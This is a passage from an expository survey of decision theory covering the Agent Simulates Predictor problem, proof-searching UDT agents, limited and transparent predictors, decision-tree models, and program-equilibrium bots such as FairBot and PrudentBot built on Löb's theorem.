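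### Whether the agent is right to two-box

In the failure case, the agent reasons in PA and the predictor in ZFC. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't prove that the predictor's system yields only true predictions. A commenter on orthonormal's post suggested that two-boxing might then be the right choice.

This would depart significantly from the story. Participants in Newcomb's problem know that the predictor is reliable, and under EDT they should one-box even if the predictor's accuracy is far from perfect. Someone fairly confident in ZFC could be fairly confident in the predictor. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot act on partial confidence, so it treats an assumption that nearly all mathematicians accept as a completely open question.

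The formal version still doesn't match the story if the agent's system also proves that ZFC is sound. If the predictor found a proof of two-boxing, the agent could simulate the predictor, find the same proof and conclude that it would two-box. From that it would also prove that if it one-boxes, it gets $1,001,000, since an implication with a false first half is true. It would then take one box, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. If ZFC is sound, the predictor therefore finds no proof of two-boxing, and what happens next depends on the default. If an agent that searches for proofs in this way can prove that the predictor's system is sound, the predictor cannot use a search that the agent can reproduce to prove what the agent will do.

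The same commenter was still troubled that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" but not "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". If the agent could prove both, they would clearly be empty statements about something that never happens, and if it could prove neither, it would at least not be misled. Instead it proves only that one-boxing pays nothing, whereas a predictor that recognised a one-boxer would have filled the box. A two-boxer would answer that $0 is correct because the box is empty.

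Drescher's agent assigns the prediction probability 1 and holds it fixed while comparing the two acts, which amounts to a claim about what one-boxing would bring. The proof-searching agent makes no such claim. When it takes both boxes, "If A() = 1, then U() = 0" is true, but it would be just as true with any other number in place of 0. This agent two-boxes because of which true implications it can prove, and one could accept every step of the proof while rejecting step 3 of Drescher's argument.

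### Deciding before simulating

Nesov suggested that the agent might choose not to simulate the predictor. The agent could decide quickly, using little of its computing power, so that a weak predictor could follow its computation.

An agent could work in two stages. In the first stage, it searches only short proofs and decides whether to commit to one-boxing immediately. If it commits, the predictor can trace the first stage within its own limit and prove that the agent will take one box, whatever it computes afterwards. If the agent can prove this, it commits and gets the million. This in effect puts it in the position of orthonormal's successful agent, which searches less far than the predictor.

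The proof-based versions of UDT cannot do this because they have no rule for when to stop thinking. Such an agent considers only what follows from "A() returns 1". That statement doesn't imply that A() returned 1 early enough for the predictor to notice, so the agent finds no proof that one-boxing leads to a full box. One commenter asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any long proof leads to only $1,000, and then use a shorter one. The reply was that it could prove this, but its decision rule doesn't let it ignore a proof it has already found.

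Nesov also sketched a way to keep the prediction open while the agent decides. His predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes and expects two-boxing if it finds none. An agent that one-boxes early enough then needs to know only that a short enough proof of its one-boxing exists, not that the predictor's system is consistent. The agent also plays chicken with the prediction, which means that during a brief first stage it two-boxes if it can prove that the predictor expects one-boxing. If the systems are sound, it will find no such proof during that stage, because finding one would make the prediction wrong. But it might still prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor expects one-boxing, and this is enough to act on.

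Slepnev and other participants found this hard to follow. They reasoned that if the predictor expects one-boxing, a proof of this exists that traces the predictor's computation, and an agent that searches far enough must find it. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't search that far. The first stage is very short compared with what the agent could do, and the agent decides before it could complete the simulation. He did not prove that an agent and a predictor built this way would arrive at one-boxing, and he left the general method as an open problem.

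Another proposal was for the agent to search the world program for all subprograms that provably return the same value as A(), including the predictor, and replace them all with each act in turn. The agent would then treat the prediction as its own choice even if it could also calculate the prediction. Slepnev replied that this resembled his earlier idea of rewriting U() as a function of A()'s output and picking the act that maximises that function. Many such functions are provably correct, and the agent may find an unhelpful one first. If it finds the constant function "return 1000", its choice appears to make no difference, so it may take both boxes, and U() does then return 1,000.

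Alex Mennen, another forum contributor, worked out an algorithm that can commit to one-boxing and then finish simulating the predictor. A commenter tested it with two changes to the problem.

In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a complete simulation of the predictor before announcing its choice. Committing early now seems impossible, because the agent cannot prove that any output has a positive payoff until it has checked the simulation. Mennen replied that the agent could divide its output into parts and choose them separately, settling on "one box" before working on the simulation. It would need a rule for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. It would also have to trust itself to produce a correct simulation later, which might require leaving the simulation to a simpler subroutine whose behaviour is easier to prove things about.

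The second change, which is harder to deal with, encrypts the description of the problem, with the simulation of the predictor as the key. The agent doesn't know that it faces Newcomb's problem until it has run the simulation, and by then it knows the prediction. Mennen suggested that the agent might use what it had learned from the simulation only to read the description, and that the predictor might assume a correct simulation and consider only how the agent would treat the decrypted problem. The commenter then asked on what principle UDT would set aside conclusions it had already reached, and Mennen replied that he had no good answer.

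Mennen's algorithm also has trouble with a predictor that has more computing power and stronger axioms. The agent can't prove that those axioms are consistent, so Mennen lets it assign a probability to their consistency and compare expected payoffs conditional on each act. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will choose well and that the predictor's axioms are consistent. It may then consider two-boxing so unlikely that the best explanation for it would be that the axioms were inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so depending on its design, the predictor may fill the box whatever the agent does.

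If e is the probability that two-boxing would be a plain mistake, and the only alternative is an inconsistent predictor that fills the box, then two-boxing is worth

e × 1,000 + (1 − e) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × e.

One-boxing is worth at most $1,000,000, so two-boxing looks better whenever e is below 0.001. So the agent takes one box only if it doubts its own judgement enough. Mennen thought this much self-doubt would have terrible consequences in problems with several successive decisions, where an agent has to rely on its later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expected payoffs with a measure of what would happen if the agent chose each act, but had no coherent way to define one.

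## The weak predictor as a step limit and as a decision tree

The proof-search versions of Agent Simulates Predictor depend on axioms and defaults that aren't in Drescher's story. Two simpler formal versions avoid most of them. One limits the predictor to a fixed number of computing steps, and the other represents the agent's choices as a tree and leaves out computation.

### A predictor that runs the agent for N steps

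In March 2012 Slepnev described the limited predictor problem, in which the predictor runs the agent's own program for N steps. If the program has returned an answer by then, that answer is the prediction. If it hasn't, the predictor assumes two-boxing. As a world program:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if run(A, N) == 1 else 0   # run A for at most N steps
    if A() == 1:
        return box2
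    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

| | Agent answers within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The one-line program "return 1" still gets the million unless N is very small. The problem is only difficult for a general-purpose agent that receives the code of U() and has to work out what to do.

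If such an agent tries to simulate the predictor, the box will be empty. The predictor runs the agent's first N steps, so simulating it takes the agent more than N steps, and by then the predictor has given up. An agent that counts its steps can know that the box is empty without finishing the simulation. Once past step N, it also knows that it is not the predictor's copy, because the predictor stopped the copy at step N. CDT, EDT and UDT then all recommend taking both boxes for $1,000. Before step N, the agent might still be the copy, like Neal's simulated participant, and CDT can recommend taking one box.

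### An agent with a halting oracle

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the problem if N is large enough. Its oracle does all the difficult computation, and each question to the oracle counts as a single step. If the agent considers only the four payoffs that the boxes allow, it asks at most ten questions, one about each of the two acts when it plays chicken and one about each of the eight pairings of an act with a payoff. The agent's formal system can therefore prove that the agent finishes within some fixed number of steps. If N exceeds that number, the system also proves that the predictor's run gives the same answer as A(), and the agent takes one box for the same reason as in the ordinary program.

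This predictor also needs an oracle, because it has to run the agent's code, including the oracle calls. With the oracle it can run that code to the end, so it is hardly weaker than the agent in any way that matters to Drescher's story.

### When N is a random number

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself. Slepnev at first thought he could write a program that would solve the problem for every N above some bound, but then he found an obstacle. Suppose, for example, that N is near 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and its binary digits follow no pattern.

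1. The predictor's code has to specify N, which takes about 40 bits.
2. A proof about what U() returns has to quote U(), so it contains those 40 bits as well.
3. There are 2^40 strings of 40 bits. An agent that tries all strings in order of length therefore goes through about N of them before it reaches any that could contain N.
4. The rest of the proof also takes up space. If it needs another 1,000 bits, the agent has to try about 2^1,040 strings, while the predictor stops after about 2^40 steps.

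A larger N doesn't help. Raising N from about 2^40 to about 2^80 lets the predictor run 2^40 times as long, but N then takes 80 bits to write, so the agent's search also becomes 2^40 times as long. Most values of N have this problem because few numbers have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^30 strings shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2^40 have a description that short.

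The argument applies to an agent that generates every candidate proof from scratch. The agent already has the code of U(), so a search that started from that code might avoid some of the computation.

### An agent that reasons about its own running time

Some enormous numbers have very short definitions. One reader's example was 3^^^3, which is far too large to write out in digits but takes five characters to define. For numbers like this, Slepnev adapted an agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*. The original agent has no oracle and no fixed limit on the length of proofs:

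1. It searches for theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" until it has at least one for each act. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
2. It then searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for one that A() does not return some act a. If it finds one, it returns a at once.
3. Otherwise it returns the act with the highest payoff from step 1.

Step 2 plays chicken again, but the proofs that the agent has already found set the limit on its search. The post considers a world that pays 5 for act 1 and 10 for act 2. Suppose the agent first found a spurious proof that act 2 pays 0. That proof has to at least state the world program, so L is probably greater than the program's length, and a search up to 10^L should then find the ordinary proof that act 2 pays 10. Together the two proofs show that A() does not return 2. The agent would find this in step 2 and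 return 2, so its system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof in step 1. The argument fails for problems in which a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the ordinary one.

Slepnev's version for the limited predictor adds a function g(L), an upper limit on the agent's running time when the proofs it needs have length L. The agent can use theorems of the form "if A() = a and A() takes fewer than g(L) steps, then U() = u". If g(L) is less than N, the predictor can finish running an agent that takes fewer than g(L) steps, so one-boxing leads to a full box. The agent finds the proof of this and takes one box in fewer than g(L) steps, which makes both conditions of the theorem true.

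If L is 1,000 and the formal language has ten symbols, step 2 covers about 10^(10^1,000) strings, and N has to be larger than that. N = 10^(10^10,000) is large enough, and its definition takes only about a dozen characters. In general, the agent succeeds if the predictor's code defines N with three stacked exponentials or something more compact, and the rest of the proof is not too long. The agent fails if the code writes N out in digits, however large N is.

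A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't stop its search in step 2 at length L + 1, and was told that this would probably work in practice. The longer search was mainly for "psychological reassurance" and made it easier to prove things about the agent. With the shorter search and the same L, N would only have to be somewhat greater than 10^1,001.

Another reader doubted that the theorems need a condition on running time, since any proof that one-boxing pays a million would have to deal with running time anyway. But without the condition, the agent has to prove that it will finish in time, which depends on how soon it finds that same proof. Slepnev thought the point was tricky, and the reader came to agree that a short proof isn't obviously available. The condition lets the agent assume that it finishes in time, and the agent can make that assumption true by stopping.

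### What the step limit changes

In the ordinary world program, any two agents that return 1 get the same payoff, but here one can get $1,000,000 and the other nothing because it was slower. Slepnev defines a wider class of problems in which the payoff depends only on the returned value and the running time, and returning the same value sooner never lowers the payoff. He suggests that a program could control other facts about itself in the same way, such as how much memory it uses or whether it runs for an even number of clock cycles.

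The agent also never examines the prediction separately. It only needs to prove what would be in the box if it answered quickly. The agents in the proof-search versions of Agent Simulates Predictor lose the million because they first prove what is in the box and then compare the acts with that amount held fixed. Extra computing power does no harm in the limited predictor problem as long as the agent can stop before using it.

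The predictor is now right about every two-boxer and every fast one-boxer, but wrong about every slow one-boxer. This violates Neal's condition that the predictor be right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers.

### Transparent Newcomb

The decision-tree version treats an agent that can work out the prediction as if it faced the transparent variant of Newcomb's problem. In that variant, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing it full.

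This rule avoids trouble with agents who would contradict any forecast of their actual choice, but it makes some of the predictor's successes impossible to check. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, some people are indignant to find the second box empty. They may insist they would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full, but the predictor's record covers only people who saw it full.

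FDT, unlike CDT and EDT, leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full, and its reason for doing so doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to an empty box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let q be the probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing the second one empty. The expected payoffs of the two possible responses to a full box are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
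- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

One-boxing is better for every q.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. With the blindfold on, it can't see whether the second box holds the million, so it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes only that box and probably gets the million. Without it, the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor expects this and leaves the second box empty. In Drescher's story, calculating the prediction harms the agent in the same way.

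### Decision trees with one player

Slepnev set out the tree format in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it 2014). Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which gives the payoff. At each branching point, either the player chooses the branch or chance picks it with fixed probabilities. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, so the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the rule with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree.

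For Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, the tree has one decision point for the simulation and another for the real choice, both in the same information set. The best rule is again to one-box with certainty. The agent can find this rule without any credence that it is the simulation, because the model never assigns probabilities to the points within an information set. A CDT agent, by contrast, one-boxes here only if it thinks it might be the simulation.

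The format does require deciding whether copies of the agent toss separate coins, because the best rule can depend on this, as in the earlier example of an agent that pays $1 to pick a box. Slepnev assumed that they do, while the researcher Scott Garrabrant thought the right assumption for a given agent was an empirical question.

Slepnev said in the post that decision trees could not capture Agent Simulates Predictor, because uncertainty about logical facts is the whole point of the problem. A commenter, lackofcheese, responded with a tree for it.

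### One choice for each prediction

In this tree, the agent has one information set where it learns that the prediction is one-boxing and another where it learns that the prediction is two-boxing. It therefore has four deterministic policies.

| If the agent finds that one-boxing is the prediction | If the agent finds that two-boxing is the prediction | Probability that the predictor expects one-boxing | Expected payoff |
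|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | x | $1,000 + $999,000 × x |
| both boxes | one box | y | $1,001,000 × y |
| both boxes | both boxes | 0 | $1,000 |

The story doesn't determine x or y. If the agent always matches the prediction, either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor will make. Neither prediction would be correct if the agent always contradicts it.

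The best policy hardly depends on these unknowns. One-boxing throughout is worth $1,000,000, which is more than two-boxing throughout. Matching the prediction can equal that value only if x = 1. Contradicting the prediction is better only if 1,001,000 × y > 1,000,000, which means y > 1000/1001, or about 0.999. Otherwise the agent should one-box whatever it learns about the prediction.

lackofcheese guessed that the natural reading was x = y = 0. More specific predictors give other values:

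| How the predictor fills the box | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent would one-box on seeing the box full | 1 | 0 |
| If it finds a proof that the agent will one-box | 1 | 0 |
| Unless it finds a proof that the agent will two-box | 0 | 1 |

The first row is transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The values in the other two rows assume that the predictor's formal system is sound, that its search is long enough, and that there is a short proof that the agent follows its policy.

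In the second row, if the system proved that the matching agent one-boxes, the predictor would fill the box and the agent would one-box. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent one-boxes, which gives x = 1. If the system proved that the contradicting agent one-boxes, the predictor would fill the box and the agent would two-box, so the system would have proved something false. The predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the box empty, which gives y = 0.

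In the third row, the predictor looks for proofs of two-boxing instead. The same use of Löb's theorem shows that the matching agent two-boxes, so x = 0. No sound system proves that the contradicting agent two-boxes, because it would one-box if the predictor found such a proof. The predictor therefore fills the box by default, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. So the exception for y above 1000/1001 can arise just from changing what the predictor does when it finds no proof.

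The table of policies assumes that the predictor recognises an agent that always makes the same choice, which is doubtful for a weak predictor. In the limited predictor problem, an agent that spends more than N steps calculating the prediction always finds that the predictor predicts two-boxing. The matching and contradicting agents then have x = 0 and y = 0, as lackofcheese guessed. But an agent that calculates the prediction first and one-boxes regardless also finds an empty box, so it gets $0 instead of the $1,000,000 in the table.

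### Two calculations that cannot both finish

The contradicting agent appeared in an earlier debate about free choice. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that a person who wanted to avoid prediction could copy the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite, so even the best possible predictor would be wrong. In 1966, Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation to finish, even though the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

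Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept this. For any avoider, some predictor may be able to do enough calculation, and for any predictor, some avoider may be able to do enough. It doesn't follow that a predictor and an avoider can both finish when matched against each other. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts correctly, but if it doesn't finish, it can only guess. If both could calculate without limit, neither would ever stop.

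In transparent Newcomb, the agent can learn the prediction by looking, so contradicting it takes no effort. If the agent instead has to calculate the prediction by simulating the predictor, and the predictor works by simulating the agent, at most one of them finishes. The value of y then describes how the predictor guesses. The limited predictor always guesses two-boxing, so an agent that runs longer than the predictor and contradicts its guess takes only one box, which is empty.

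### Whether the tree is the right one

Slepnev replied to lackofcheese that we have to deal with uncertainty about logical facts directly and not leave it "unspecified behind diagrams". He had made the same objection to a tree for counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If the coin lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money. For the logical version, which uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, lackofcheese drew a chance node with two equally likely branches, one for each possible result. But one of those branches contains a false mathematical statement. Slepnev asked how we know that calculating the digit by another method would give the same result in that branch, "rather than blow up the calculator or something". He thought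 a precise answer would look more like a program or a set of logical formulas than a diagram.

lackofcheese agreed that the general problem still needed solving. A tree has an uncontroversial best strategy, but that helps only if a theory explains why the tree should have this shape and not another. A two-boxer could draw Agent Simulates Predictor with a chance node at the root that fills the box with some fixed probability, whatever the agent's policy is. Taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more at each information set. Both trees have the same boxes and the same order of events. They differ over whether the prediction varies with the policy, which is what UDT and CDT disagree about in the first place. lackofcheese defended his tree by appeal to the reasoning behind timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, so the theory was doing the work.

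Slepnev did take one suggestion from the exchange. Drescher's transparent predictor considers only an agent that sees a full box, and Slepnev wondered whether the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor should likewise predict what the agent would do if it concluded that the box was full. That would give x = 1 and y = 0. However, showing a simulated agent a full box is easier than convincing it of a false answer to a calculation. An agent able to check the calculation would run into the difficulty that Slepnev raised about the digit of pi.

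### What remains of Drescher's story

| In Drescher's story | Limited predictor problem | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has less computing power than the agent. | It has N steps. | The tree doesn't represent computing power. |
| The predictor reasons about the agent without simulating it in detail. | It runs the agent's program. | The tree doesn't show how it predicts. |
| The agent works out the prediction before choosing. | Doing so by simulation takes too long to win the million. | The agent learns it at no cost. |

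The limited predictor gives up on any agent that runs for too long, even if its choice is easy to foresee. For example, a program might calculate a trillion digits of pi, ignore them and return 1. Drescher's predictor could read the last line and fill the box, but the limited predictor would leave it empty unless N were large enough to cover the whole calculation.

lackofcheese thought that being able to simulate the predictor was no different from having transparent boxes. For choosing between the four policies it may not be, but a visible prediction can reveal much more. Arbital describes an agent that decides to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 stock index rises that day. If the predictor can foresee anything that affects the choice, a full box tells the agent that the index will rise, and it can buy options before choosing. An agent that works out a weaker predictor's forecast from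 its code learns only what it had the means to calculate anyway.

The two versions also differ on an encrypted problem that a commenter posed to Mennen, in which the agent can read the problem's description only after simulating the predictor. In the decision-tree version, the agent should still one-box after learning the prediction, and its policy is worth $1,000,000. In the step-limit version, the predictor runs the agent for N steps, and an agent that simulates the predictor step by step cannot answer in time, so the box is empty and the agent can get at most $1,000.

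## Games between programs that predict each other

In Newcomb's problem and Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor follows a fixed rule and has no payoff of its own. In a game, both players have payoffs, and each may try to predict the other. The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason identically.

### Identical reasoners

Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents who play once, without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical and cares only about its own payoff. The table gives the row agent's payoff first.

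| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with Dorothea and Theodora, CDT defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. But identical deterministic agents must act alike, so either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, and EDT, UDT and FDT therefore cooperate. If the other agent makes the same choice only with probability r, then under EDT cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so EDT cooperates when r is above 3/4.

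The argument for cooperating is older than these theories. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. J. V. Howard later compared the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum, and Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality".

The story leaves out how the agents know that they are identical, and how similar they would have to be. The formal version supplies a mechanism by having each player submit a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a term that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

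### Running the other program or comparing its code

An obvious approach, running the other program and copying what it does, fails when both programs use it. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever acts.

A little randomness solves the problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program of Oesterheld's that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, after 1/ε − 1 simulations on average. Every program further up the chain copies it, so both players cooperate with probability 1. A player who switches to a program that always defects still gets cooperation with probability ε, for an expected payoff of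 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

With three players, each simulation would start 2 − 2ε more on average, so for small ε the simulations might never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program draw a random depth and simulate the others only at smaller depths. If all programs can read the same random numbers, this method can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

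Tennenholtz's programs compare source code. The simplest, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. Preston McAfee and Howard had each proposed this program in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory. These two versions would defect against each other because their text differs. A list of approved programs would help only if the programmers had anticipated each other's versions.

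### Löb's theorem

A more flexible program could search for a proof of what the other program does and respond to that, regardless of how the other program is written. Whether two such programs can cooperate depends on Löb's theorem, which is also the source of the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten-dollar example.

Let S be PA or a stronger system whose axioms a program can list. The theorem says that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", it also proves P. One might expect S to prove "if S proves P, then P" for every P, since this says only that S can be trusted about P. In fact S proves it only for statements that it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

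1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P".
2. Let T be S with the extra axiom that P is false. Then T proves that S doesn't prove P.
3. A contradiction in T would give a proof of P in S. So T can infer from step 2 that T itself is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so T is inconsistent.
5. S together with "P is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that S proves P.

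Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's if we take P to be a contradiction, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

### Two FairBots

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as the program that cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent with the definition.

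Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if PA proves B, then A is true. PA can establish both facts from the code.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
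4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Slepnev was the first to prove this. The proof doesn't rely on the two programs being the same, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues call the cooperation robust because it doesn't require the programs to have the same source code. They call a program unexploitable if no other program can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program does too.

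The two FairBots can use different formal systems. They still cooperate if one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second system is unsound, however, so a FairBot that uses it can be exploited. For example, it would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction, and that program would defect.

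The result depends on which action needs a proof. Consider a program that defects if it proves that the other program defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and calls FairBot with a limit on proof length DupocBot.

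They also settle the open problem of what happens when DupocBot and CupodBot play each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. In their formal system, the same swap turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

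### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

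CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes only because PrudentBot checks this condition in PA+1 rather than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, which PA+1 assumes but PA cannot prove. PrudentBot passes its own test for the same reason. Once the second condition holds, PrudentBot behaves like FairBot, so Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation, whether PrudentBot plays FairBot or a copy of itself.

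The table gives the row program's payoff, assuming that the formal systems are sound.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program must check how the other program treats third parties. Suppose its choice depends only on what it can prove about how the other program acts towards it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. It therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and has to cooperate with both.

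Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, against the objection that doing so is nothing to be proud of. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. With suitable payoffs, the virus is equivalent to CooperateBot, because it could have mutated into something worse but didn't. Nobody thinks the person should therefore repay the virus by spreading it.

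No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. A less contrived example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot.

### When proofs have a maximum length

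FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, search through infinitely many proofs. A real program would have to stop at some maximum proof length k. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to hold with suitable limits, and for FairBot they do. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate once k is large enough. Levine says that how large k has to be is still an open question, and suggests starting by calculating the smallest sufficient k for a few simple programs.

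PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Showing that limited FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that no proof of length k or less shows DefectBot cooperating. That amounts to proving that the system has no contradiction of roughly length k, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit into about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot has the same limit for both of its conditions, it cooperates with itself and with limited FairBot if the proofs fit, and defects against both if they don't. Allowing longer proofs for the second condition is the natural substitute for the stronger system PA+1.

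Their work also corrects a published example. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent if its proof search limit is high enough. If it finds the proof, it defects, which makes that statement true because the first half is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. The program goes wrong in the same way as the agent that takes $5 because it has proved that the $10 bill is worthless.

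### From the twins to the programs

The program game explains how two reasoners can know enough about each other to cooperate, which the twin story assumes. It also replaces the requirement that the two be identical with a much weaker one, that each program can prove what the other does.

However, FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so FairBot doesn't choose its action by comparing them. If a program that did compare them first proved that the other program cooperates and then held that fact fixed, it would defect, because defecting pays 3 and cooperating pays 2. This is how the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor loses the million. FairBot avoids the problem because its rule is to cooperate after finding the proof, even though defecting would pay more if the other program's action really were fixed. The theorem therefore shows what happens when two programs follow this rule, but not that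 a rational agent would follow it. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

The people who submit the programs compare payoffs, and CDT and EDT agree about what they should submit. Suppose the other player has submitted FairBot. A player who submits FairBot gets 2, and one who submits DefectBot gets 1, because the other program reads the submitted code and responds to it. This effect is causal, so CDT recommends FairBot too. CDT and EDT disagree about the twins because neither twin's choice affects the other's.

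The ability to read code doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues examined a set of eight programs and found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and universal defection. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and every population they sampled ended up cooperating fully. In another experiment, the programs had only uncertain information about each other. In one version, a program needed to be 80% confident that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with before cooperating. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. These results assume that the short proofs of consistency don't exist. If they do,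 cooperation still emerges when the programs know enough about each other, but there isn't a single threshold.

### Naming numbers that sum to ten

Bargaining has no obvious outcome to aim for, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, and the human knows this.

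If the human writes n, the agent's best answer is 10 − n, which the human can work out without simulating anything. Writing 10 would be riskier than writing 9, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote. So the human writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1, since 1 is better than nothing. The agent therefore gets a tenth of the money, although it is the better predictor.

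Without simulation, any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. The human gets the larger share by being predictable. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that showing the other player one's number and leaving the room would have the same effect. That post uses a smaller version with a maximum total of 3, in which the players in effect choose between 1 and 2.

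| | B names 1 | B names 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A names 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
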